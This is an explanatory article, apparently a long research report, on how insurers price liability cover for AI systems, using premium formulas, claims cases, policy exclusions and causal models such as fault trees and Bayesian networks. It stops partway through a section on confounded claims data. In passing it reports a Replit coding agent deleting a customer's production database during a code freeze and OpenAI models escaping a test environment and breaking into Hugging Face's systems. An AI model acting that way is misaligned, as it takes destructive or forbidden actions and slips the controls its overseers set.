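# Pricing liability insurance for AI systems with causal models of failure

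## How does an insurer set the price of a liability policy?

Liability insurance pays the damages a policyholder owes for harming other people, whether a court awards them or the two sides agree on them, and usually the policyholder's legal fees too. Doctors, builders and carmakers routinely buy it. Companies that make or use artificial intelligence (AI) now have reason to buy it too, since a chatbot can give a customer harmful advice, and an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little human oversight, can send money to the wrong account. Insurers ordinarily set prices using records of past claims, but they have few such records for AI. One possible substitute is a causal model, a diagram that shows which events cause which others, and with what probability.

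### Harm to others and the policyholder's own losses

A liability policy covers a legal duty to pay for harm, and the legal scholar Anat Lior (2022) points out in *Insuring AI* that businesses would not buy such policies if the law imposed no such duty. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes four routes by which American law might make someone pay for harm that an AI system causes. (Three of its authors worked for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or for Aioi R&D Lab.) Negligence law requires reasonable care. Products liability falls on the seller of a defective product even if the seller was careful. A stricter rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, which stay risky however much care people take. Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and courts could plausibly extend that rule to AI agents.

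First-party insurance, unlike liability insurance, covers damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or income. The trade association techUK (2026) gives the example of the property company Zillow, whose house-pricing algorithm worked in testing and then lost $300 million in market conditions outside its training data. A liability policy would not have covered this loss because the money was Zillow's own. Air Canada, by contrast, owed money to a customer because its chatbot had invented a refund policy and the airline had to honour the promised discount. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies need both kinds of cover. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so they have a stake in the market they describe.

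### Frequency times severity

An insurer has to price a policy before it knows what the policy will cost, unlike a soup company, which knows what a can cost to make before selling it. Werner and Modlin start from this difficulty in their 2016 textbook for the Casualty Actuarial Society, the American professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance. Their basic equation sets the premium, the price of the policy, equal to the sum of losses, the cost of handling claims, other expenses and profit. The insurer can budget for the expenses but has to estimate the losses.

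Actuaries usually split that estimate into frequency and severity. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of risk, such as one house insured for one year. Severity is the average cost of a claim. In Werner and Modlin's example, 2,000,000 units produce 100,000 claims that cost $300 million in total, so the frequency is 5% and the severity is $3,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $150 per unit.

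Both numbers normally come from claims records. *Premium Foundations* (Sahasrabuddhe, Frees and Garrido), a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives the usual span of data as three to seven years, long enough to smooth out lucky and unlucky years. The actuary then adjusts the record for inflation, changes in the law and anything else that will make next year differ from the past. The aim is never to recover past losses, which matter only as evidence about future ones.

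A fictitious software company sells an AI agent to shops for handling refunds. An insurer expects the agent to cause at most one liability loss in the coming year, of one of three sizes: $200,000 with probability 8%, $1.1 million with probability 1.5%, or $10 million with probability 0.5%. The frequency is 10% and the severity is $825,000, so the expected loss is $82,500.

### Retention and limit

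The insurer covers only part of the policyholder's potential losses. The retention is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, either a fixed first slice (a deductible) or a fixed share. The limit is the most that the policy will pay. Contracts can combine all three, as in the simulated market of *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), where the insurer pays a set share of losses above a deductible, up to a limit. Professional liability policies often have two limits, one for each claim and one for the whole year.

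With a deductible D and a limit M, a loss of size X costs the insurer

L = min( max(X − D, 0), M ).

Suppose the software company accepts a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $5 million.

| Loss to others | Probability | Insurer pays | Probability × payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| $200,000 | 8% | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| $1.1 million | 1.5% | $1 million | $15,000 |
| $10 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $25,000 |

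The insurer's expected loss drops to $48,000. The software company bears the other $34,500, of which $25,000 comes from the 1-in-200 case in which the damage exceeds the limit. That case also accounts for more than half of the insurer's $48,000.

### The loading, and the premium formula

An insurer that charged $48,000 would break even on average, before paying any staff, and a single bad year could ruin it. So it adds a loading for expenses, profit and the capital that bad years require. A simple formula for the whole premium is

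P = (1 + a) E[L] + b CVaR(L).

Here P is the premium and L is the insurer's payment during the policy period, which is unknown at signing. E[L] is the expected loss. The number a is the part of the loading that grows with the expected loss, mostly expenses and ordinary profit. CVaR(L), the conditional value-at-risk, is the average payment in the worst outcomes, in this example the worst 5%. The number b is the insurer's charge for holding capital, per dollar of CVaR(L).

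To find the CVaR, fill up the worst 5% of probability from the top. The $5 million payment takes 0.5 percentage points and the $1 million payment takes 1.5. The remaining 3 points come out of the 8 that belong to the $100,000 payment. The average is

(0.5 × $5,000,000 + 1.5 × $1,000,000 + 3 × $100,000) / 5 = $860,000.

With a = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the premium is 1.25 × $48,000 + 0.05 × $860,000, or $60,000 + $43,000 = $103,000.

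The second term makes a large difference to the premium. A policy with a 48% chance of a $100,000 payment and no chance of a larger one also has an expected loss of $48,000, so a formula with only the first term would price both policies at $60,000. But the worst 5% of outcomes on this policy average just $100,000, so its tail charge is $5,000 and its full premium is $65,000.

The formula is a rearrangement of one that Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) propose for AI errors in *Algorithmic Insurance*. Their premium is (1 + μ)E[L] + r(CVaR(L) − E[L]), where μ covers administration and profit and r is the insurer's cost of holding capital against payments beyond the expected ones. The two formulas are equal when a = μ − r and b = r, so the example has μ = 0.30 and r = 0.05. The charge for capital follows the logic of Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, which require enough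 capital to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in 200 years. The investors who supply that capital want a return on it. By the arithmetic in *Premium Foundations*, if an insurer holds $1 of capital for every $2 of premium, its owners want a 12% return after tax, and the tax rate is 30%, profit must be about 8.6% of the premium, less whatever the capital earns from investments.

The insurer has to judge how heavily to charge for the tail, and the price is very sensitive to that judgment. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also consider a more cautious insurer that applies the full loading to the CVaR and charges (1 + μ)CVaR(L). For the refund agent that comes to $1,118,000, more than a fifth of the limit, which few buyers seem likely to pay.

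### Why pooling makes claims predictable

The insurer's payment on the refund agent's policy averages $48,000, but its standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, is about $372,000. Insurance is viable as a business because an insurer holds many policies. If the losses are independent, meaning that a claim on one policy doesn't change the chance of a claim on another, the standard deviation of the average payment is that of a single policy divided by the square root of the number of policies. Across 100 such policies it is about $37,200 per policy. Across 10,000 it is about $3,700, or 8% of the expected loss. Under the law of large numbers, the average loss across many independent, similar risks settles near its expected value.

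Pooling also reduces the capital an insurer needs. In a book of 10,000 independent policies, few have a bad year at the same time, so the average payment per policy in the worst 5% of years is only about $56,000, compared with $860,000 for a single policy on its own. An insurer that applies the formula to each policy separately should therefore account for the rest of its book when choosing b. A large insurer with well-spread risks can safely charge much less than $43,000 for the tail.

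All of this depends on losses being independent, which is why *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independence among the classic tests of whether a risk is insurable. Other tests include whether losses happen by chance, whether the largest possible loss is bounded, and whether there is a premium both the insurer and the buyer would accept.

### Moral hazard, adverse selection and reinsurance

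Insurance can lead policyholders to take less care because someone else bears the loss, a tendency called moral hazard. A software company with full cover, for example, has less reason to pay for another month of testing. The standard remedy is the retention, which leaves the policyholder with some money at stake in every claim.

Adverse selection arises before a policy is signed, when an insurer cannot tell risky applicants from careful ones. Suppose half of the applicants have an expected loss of $20,000 and half $76,000. If the insurer bases its price on the average of $48,000, the careful half pays too much and the risky half too little. If the careful applicants leave, the average expected loss rises to $76,000, and the old price no longer covers it. Insurers respond by sorting customers by risk. Early underwriters at Lloyd's of London based their rates for ships partly on each vessel's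 design and protection, and American fire insurers in the eighteenth century considered the type of roof, according to a study text from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2021). According to the same text, people persistently misunderstand how accurate such pricing is. Actuaries estimate losses far more accurately for groups than for any one customer.

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy from other insurers, either for a single policy or for a whole class of business. The refund agent's insurer might keep the first $1 million of each claim and pay a reinsurer to cover the rest. This lets a small insurer offer a $5 million limit that it could not safely carry alone, but it must then recover the reinsurer's premium from the customer along with its other costs.

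### Where AI strains the method

The first thing insurers lack for AI is claims history. Lior observes that they can usually price a risk because they have seen it before, and with AI they mostly have not. The size of losses is as hard to estimate as their frequency, since Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever record exact dollar costs. The missing data matters most for large losses. If the chance of the $10 million loss were 1% instead of 0.5%, the premium on the refund agent would rise from $103,000 to $158,750. Yet an insurer that had covered 100 such agents for a year would have a 61% chance of seeing no large loss at the lower rate and a 37% chance at the higher one, so a year without a large loss would barely help it tell which rate was right.

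AI systems can also change too quickly for an ordinary policy, which runs for a year and assumes that the risk at the end will resemble the risk at the start. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a policy year. Losses may not grow in proportion, but customers will be giving these systems different work by the end of the policy than they described at the start. Even an unmodified system may run well for months and then fail when its input data shift, as techUK notes. Litigated liability claims typically take three to ten years to pay out, so an insurer may not learn the final cost of a policy sold today until long after the system it covered is obsolete.

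The third strain is on pooling itself. *Insuring Algorithmic Operations* (2026) describes businesses concentrating their liability in a small number of complex, drifting models, and Weil and colleagues warn that one model's failure may affect many applications. Most AI products are built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models from a handful of companies. Trout and colleagues put the top three providers' share of deployments at over 80%. Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one event will cause claims on many policies at once. An insurer with 10,000 policies like the refund agent's would collect about $1.03 billion in premiums, but a single defect that caused claims up to the limit on every policy would cost it $50 billion.

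## What claims do AI systems cause, and how is cover for them sold today?

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. He relied on this and later brought a claim, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him CAD 812, the smallest of the AI losses that the Washington think tank CSIS lists in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A liability insurer would probably have paid none of the award, because almost any business deductible is larger, but it might have covered the airline's legal fees.

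In July 2025, during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held the live data for the customer's product. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) cites the case, which is number 1152 in the public AI Incident Database. Like Zillow's, the customer's loss was a first-party loss, so a liability insurer would be involved only if the customer demanded compensation from Replit.

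The most serious claims concern deaths. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued its maker, OpenAI, in 2025. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health (cited in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). Trout and colleagues read the shift from disputes over refund policies to wrongful-death suits as a sign that the worst AI losses are growing. They may be right, but chatbots also gained hundreds of millions of users in those years, and the worst outcome tends to be worse among many more conversations, even if each conversation is no more dangerous.

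CSIS uses four cases to show how widely the sums vary: the CAD 812 award, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake (AI-generated media impersonating a real person), a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. CSIS attributes all four to systems that confidently generate false content, but fraudsters deceived Arup on purpose, and Anthropic settled over pirated books used in training. The $110 million is the amount a plaintiff asked for, and nobody has paid it. An insurer would sort these cases under several policies, and the sums probably vary much less within each type of loss than across all four cases.

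### What the incident and lawsuit counts contain

In September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*. (Romanosky also co-wrote Trout and colleagues' report.) It used two existing databases to examine cases involving generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In the AI Incident Database, 599 of 713 such incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. In the Database of AI Litigation, 150 of 249 such lawsuits (60%) accused developers of violating intellectual property or training their models improperly. Hinton (2026) summarised the RAND report for the insurance trade in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

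Companies that only use AI rarely appear in either set, as Sellers (2026) told insurance brokers in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. Most of the brokers' clients are such companies. They rarely appear partly because suits about training data reach only the few companies that train large models, and a company hit by a deepfake is usually the victim of a crime and owes nobody damages. These companies' own mistakes may also be small enough to settle privately, as Air Canada could have done.

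Insurers suspect that they are also missing many AI losses in their own records. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI would not be among the insurer Allianz Commercial's 20 largest causes of loss, although businesses rank it as their second-biggest risk. Allianz attributes this to claims staff filing AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' insurance, and to employees often using AI tools without approval, which leaves little record. The company's press release, *Allianz* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), gives the examples of accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems in cars and shareholder suits accusing executives of misleading statements about AI. Allianz expects such cases to cost the industry about $100 million. The labelling problem is real, although insurers have a commercial reason to believe in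 hidden losses. A claim against a lawyer who filed an AI-invented citation, for example, is recorded like any other malpractice claim. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters of lawyers' liability already see losses rising as the profession adopts AI.

*Smart Systems, Blind Spots* counts more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Hill and Pocock wrote the report for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, with MIT and Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance. Patent and copyright claims make up only 23% of the suits, or about 160, which is close to RAND's 150. The two counts differ mainly in the number of other suits, which is about 100 in RAND's count and at least 540 in the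 report's. Claims against users of AI would fall in this group, so how rare they appear depends heavily on which database an actuary uses.

Neither count gives a frequency in the insurer's sense, because an actuary would also need to know how many companies were using AI, for what, and for how long. In Testudo's data, new suits rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025. The rise could reflect more use, more dangerous use, or plaintiffs who are more willing to sue, and each would affect next year's price differently.

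### From a harm to a paid claim

A harm costs a liability insurer money only if somebody had a legal duty to the victim, the victim can show fault or a defect, that fault or defect caused the harm, and the policy covers the result.

Suppose the refund agent from the earlier example sends $1.1 million to the wrong people, and a shop demands the money from the software company. What the company owes depends first on their contract, and software contracts often limit the seller's liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports comparable terms at Anthropic and other providers. If the software company built its agent on a model sold under such terms and pays $60,000 a year for it, it can recover at most $60,000 from the provider, even if the model was at fault. Intellectual property claims are an exception,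 because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against them. The software company could put a similar cap in its own contracts with shops, and an insurer should ask whether it has, because the cap would limit the largest losses.

A cap binds only the people who agreed to it. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to these requests when CSIS published its account of the incident. A victim without a contract has to rely on general law and will often need to prove negligence.

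Many legal scholars think this proof will usually be infeasible because nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision, so they favour strict liability, which would make commercial AI distributors pay regardless of fault. Mark Geistfeld disagrees in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (abstract on LexBlog), arguing that the standard theory is biased towards strict liability. The dispute affects pricing because strict liability would lead to paid claims for more of the same harms.

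It can also be hard to tell what caused a loss. The shop might have lost money because of the model, the software company's instructions to it, the shop's own settings, or a customer who tricked the agent. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells expect arguments over the cause, but doubt that uncertainty alone will excuse a company that did not take ordinary care.

*Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, found that judges mainly apply existing doctrines to disputes over AI. It also found that opinions on AI have more than doubled since 2023, that only about 13% of them involved generative AI, and that the harms in them differ from those in incident databases. In most states, a buyer who loses only money cannot recover it under products liability law and has to sue on the contract, so the shop would have a much weaker products liability claim than a person injured by a machine.

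The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes effect this month. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely. The directive protects people, not companies, and covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. It could help a bereaved family, but the refund agent's shops and Replit's business customer would need another legal basis for their claims. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the revision keeps the limits that made the original directive ineffective. A companion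 directive on AI liability would have covered claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

An insurer pays a valid legal claim only if the policy covers it. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues point out that a made-up legal citation may look like professional negligence, tampering with the documents an AI system reads may look like a cyberattack, and a fake video of an executive may look like fraud. Coverage can also depend on how a policy defines its terms. If a cyber policy covers the acts of a "user" and defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover an AI agent. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM have described four kinds of AI loss that would fall under different policies, but Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, notes that they did not say which policy would pay for which loss.

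### Silent coverage and the spread of exclusions

Most cover for AI losses today is silent coverage, meaning that an older policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, so a claim may succeed if it would have succeeded without the AI. Trout and colleagues put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. AIUC has a stake in that figure, but Romanosky and Robinson also inferred that silent insurers are the largest group, by elimination, after identifying those that exclude AI and those that expressly cover it.

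Policies that don't mention AI create a pricing problem as well as uncertainty about coverage. An insurer that doesn't know which customers use AI agents cannot charge them separately, so customers without any AI help pay for AI claims.

Insurers can avoid the uncertainty by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy forms for American insurers, made available three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes their effect on general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second removes cover for only the last of these, and the third removes cover for injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. None would make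 much difference to the refund agent, because general liability policies rarely pay for purely financial losses. Its maker would look to technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers faulty products and services. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much broader exclusion for specialty policies, which applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to April 2026 reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. CSIS also counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions during the year. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG, which has permission for one, says it has no current plans to use it. More than 80% of American property and liability policies use ISO's forms, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have added the AI exclusions. A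 lawyer whom Jergler interviewed expected wide adoption, but thought its extent would stay unclear until policies came up for renewal. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and E&O policies.

CSIS accepts that today's broad insurance policies generally cover AI, but concludes that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal", since many businesses cannot undertake what they cannot insure. It supports this with a chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap, because cyber insurers never meant to cover bodily injury, for example, and a company with several policies needs only one of them to cover a loss.

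In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that silent policies already provide cover and that explicit AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. RAND's finding that most insurers remain silent fits their account for now, but the argument about silent policies would weaken quickly if insurers began using the exclusions that regulators have approved.

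### Policies that name AI

Affirmative coverage names AI losses and states the terms on which the insurer pays for them. Insurers sell it as a separate policy or as an endorsement, an addition to an existing policy. The following terms come from CSIS's report and Hinton's summary of the RAND study.

| Seller | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Poor model performance, with wider cover for errors, bias and privacy | The performance cover, on sale since 2018, pays when a model falls below an agreed accuracy or error rate |
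| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer; Lloyd's of London syndicates carry the risk |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | For mid-sized and large companies; a claim during the policy period triggers cover |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, rights to training data, violations of the EU's AI Act | For companies building their own AI; excludes users of services such as ChatGPT |
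| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions | An addition to cyber insurance; does not cover faulty AI outputs in general |

A shop that uses the refund agent would get nothing from AXA XL's endorsement and little from Coalition's. Munich Re's performance cover has a different problem, because an agent can stay above its agreed accuracy rate all year and still make one $10 million mistake. Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 products, older policy types and exclusions, and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public materials named it. They warn that the actual contract wording would cover fewer of these threats.

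Coverage limits are small compared with the largest claims. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover by October 2025. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement, which it is paying from its own funds. Trout and colleagues believe total limits could reach the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and modelling.

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) examined for the Geneva Association why insurers hold back. They rated generative AI against nine traditional criteria of insurability and, according to CSIS, found that it violated three, strained five and met one. It failed on the largest possible loss, because of accumulation risk, and on the information gap between insurer and customer. CSIS gives the third failure as the average size of a loss in one passage and as loss frequency in another. CSIS considers the information gap the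 most fundamental failure, and proposes a federal incident database and licensed independent verifiers to narrow it.

There is demand for AI cover. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, and more than 90% saw a need for it. According to the Geneva Association's summary, companies that use generative AI heavily, or have already had a serious incident, were more interested than others. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, although heavy users might also have more to insure.

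### What insurers base the price on

For professional and technology liability, an underwriter usually multiplies the customer's revenue by a rate for its sector, then adjusts the result for the limit, the retention, past claims and answers to a questionnaire. Suppose the rate is $4 per $1,000 of revenue and the refund agent's maker has revenue of $10 million. The base price is $40,000, and the questionnaire might move it by up to 15% either way, to between $34,000 and $46,000. Even the highest price is below the $48,000 that the insurer expects to pay in claims in the earlier example. If the company let its agent approve refunds ten times as large, the price would stay the same until the company's revenue changed.

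The questionnaires are only starting to cover AI. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training company for insurance advisers, said in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that underwriters are considering whether a company has rules for AI use, controls its data and trains its staff against misuse. He could not confirm that any of these was yet a standard or decisive criterion. Beazley's underwriters already ask structured questions about AI governance before offering cover. But a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that insurers collected little data on customers' AI use and that most answers rested on opinion. Insurers also learn little from a written AI policy about how often the agent pays the wrong person.

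Specialist sellers look more closely at the system itself. Armilla says it assesses a system's design, training data, setting and controls, and combines this with trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts. Munich Re needs a measured error rate before it can insure a system. Trout and colleagues want insurers to routinely use test results when setting prices.

Prices are harder to observe than limits. American insurers generally have to file policy forms, and often rates, with state regulators, but specialists in the "surplus lines" market are largely exempt. Romanosky and Robinson found no standalone AI policies in the regulated market's filings, so buyers mostly learn the price of one from a private quotation. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than two-thirds of respondents said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. For a company that now pays $40,000,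 that means at least $4,000 extra, compared with the $103,000 that the earlier formula gave for the refund agent alone.

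## How does a causal model turn a failure into an expected claim?

To base a premium on the AI system itself rather than on the customer's revenue, an insurer has to work out how the system causes losses. It does this by tracing a mistake from the first wrong output to the paid claim and putting a probability on each step. Engineers have long done similar analyses for reactors and spacecraft, using fault trees and event trees, and more recently Bayesian networks.

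An invented example, simpler than the refund agent, can show how each of them works. An online shop has a chatbot that answers questions about refunds but cannot send money. It holds 200,000 conversations a year and misstates the shop's refund policy in 0.2% of them. A filter, which is a second program that checks each answer before the customer sees it, misses 10% of these errors. Of the errors it misses, 25% cost the customer money, and 40% of those lead to a paid claim. A claim costs $5,000 on average, including legal fees. The expected loss is

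200,000 × 0.002 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.40 × $5,000 = $20,000 a year.

Without the filter, the factor of 0.10 drops out and the expected loss is $200,000. Both figures are for the whole loss. A policy with a $100,000 deductible on each claim would pay almost none of it, so we assume the shop's policy has no deductible.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the product of how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. This is the actuary's frequency times severity, with frequency split into the first two factors. The shop's frequency is four claims a year and its severity is $5,000. A new chatbot has no claims record from which to estimate that frequency, but the shop can at least test how often the chatbot gets the policy wrong.

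### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of the method was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. NASA took longer to accept the method. An early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

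For the shop, the top event is that a customer receives a wrong statement of the refund policy. An AND gate joins two causes, because the chatbot must make an error and the filter must miss it. An OR gate might join three causes of the chatbot's error: it relies on an outdated policy document (0.12% of conversations), invents a rule (0.05%), or misreads the question (0.03%). If no two of these happen in the same conversation, the OR gate adds their rates to get 0.2%. The filter misses 10% of these errors, so the AND gate multiplies 0.2% by 10% to get 0.02% of conversations, or 40 a year.

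The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. The shop's tree has three, each pairing one cause of error with a miss by the filter, so a better filter would make all three less likely.

Multiplying at an AND gate is safe only if the filter's 10% miss rate holds for every kind of error that reaches it. Suppose the filter checks answers against the same outdated document that caused some of the chatbot's errors. It would miss all 240 errors a year that come from the document, plus 10% of the other 160, for a total of 256. Each missed error costs $500 on average (0.25 × 0.40 × $5,000), so the expected annual loss would be $128,000 instead of $20,000.

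An analyst also has to decide how far down to take the tree. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, advises stopping at components whose failure rates the analyst can obtain. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers can break a power grid down into generators and transformers with known failure rates, but cannot do this with a neural network. The shop's tree therefore has to treat the language model as a single component with one measured error rate for each type of mistake. The handbook also treats a system with a changed part as a new system, so the shop would need a new analysis whenever its provider updates the model.

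### Event trees

An event tree runs forwards from one initiating event and splits at each point where a safeguard could work or fail. Analysts commonly combine the two methods, using the event tree to set out the sequence and a fault tree to supply the probability that each safeguard fails (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). The shop's event tree begins with the chatbot's 400 errors a year.

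| What happens to the error | Probability | Errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| The filter catches it | 90% | 360 |
| The filter misses it, but the customer loses nothing | 7.5% | 30 |
| The customer loses money, but the insurer pays no claim | 1.5% | 6 |
| The customer loses money and the insurer pays a claim | 1% | 4 |

The premium formula also needs the CVaR. If the claims are independent and each costs $5,000, the number of claims in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The worst 5% of years then average 8.7 claims, so the CVaR is about $43,000. With the same loadings as before, the premium is 1.25 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $43,000, or about $27,000. The tail adds little to the premium because the shop's losses consist of many small claims. If one outdated document caused most of them, though, they would cluster in the same year and the tail would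 be heavier.

### Bayesian networks

Trees become awkward when one cause affects several steps, as the outdated document does. A Bayesian network handles this more easily. Each node in the diagram is an event or a quantity, and each arrow shows that one node's probabilities depend on another's. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of the entries that apply:

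P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

In the shop's network, arrows run from the document to both the chatbot's answer and the filter's verdict. The filter's table can then list a miss rate of 100% for errors that come from the document and 10% for the rest.

An insurer can also use the same network to work backwards from a complaint to its cause. The document causes 60% of the chatbot's errors, but 240 of the 256 that get past the filter. So when a customer complains about a wrong answer, the probability that the document caused it is 94%. Insurers can use networks in this way to update a price as evidence arrives. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the paper by Murray and colleagues, represents each of its attack scenarios as a network of this kind.

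The tables can become unmanageable, because a node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows and an insurer rarely has data for more than a few of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show a chatbot learning from its own past conversations. Touzet and colleagues point out a deeper weakness in that the choice of arrows is a strong assumption and hard to check.

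### Seeing a filter and installing one

A network can predict claims well enough to price a system as it stands, even if some of its arrows run from effect to cause. But to work out how a new filter would affect claims, the insurer needs a causal model, in which every arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing that a system has a filter from installing one. P(error | filter) is the error rate among systems that have a filter. P(error | do(filter)) is the rate that would result if every system were given a filter, whatever its owner would have chosen. In the diagram, "do" means deleting all the arrows into the filter node, setting the node to "installed", and leaving everything else unchanged. Pearl's rules for these expressions, the do-calculus, sometimes let us predict the results of an intervention from non-experimental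 data. Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding*, study the simplest such case, in which a third variable affects both the supposed cause and its effect.

The shop's figures of $20,000 and $200,000 are predictions about an intervention. They depend on the assumption that installing the filter changes nothing upstream of it, which may be wrong. If the shop trusts the filter and lets the chatbot answer harder questions, the chatbot's own error rate might rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. The filter would then miss 100 errors a year instead of 40, and the expected loss would be $50,000. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) gives a similar example from insurance, in which requiring a traveller to buy accident cover slightly raises the chance of a dangerous trip. This effect is called moral hazard, and a causal model can represent it with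 an additional arrow.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for security companies, measure a safeguard in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* by dividing the probability of catastrophe without it by the probability with it. By this measure, the shop's filter scores 10. They warn against multiplying the scores of safeguards that overlap. Two filters that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99% if their misses were independent, but barely more than 90% if they missed mostly the same errors. Their final risk scores would not help an insurer much. A warehouse robot scores about 2.6 million, with no unit, and they say such scores are only for comparison.

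### How claims data can mislead

Suppose an insurer has records from many chatbots, half of them with filters, and wants to know how large a discount to give for a filter. Without a filter, chatbots make errors in 1% of conversations in risky uses, such as explaining medical bills, and in 0.1% of conversations in safe uses, such as giving opening hours. The filter removes 90% of errors in both. Companies with risky uses are more likely to buy a filter, so 90% of the filtered chatbots are in risky uses and 90% of the unfiltered ones are in safe uses.

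| | Error rate, risky uses | Error rate, safe uses | Share in risky uses | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.19% |
| Filter | 0.1% | 0.01% | 90% | 0.091% |

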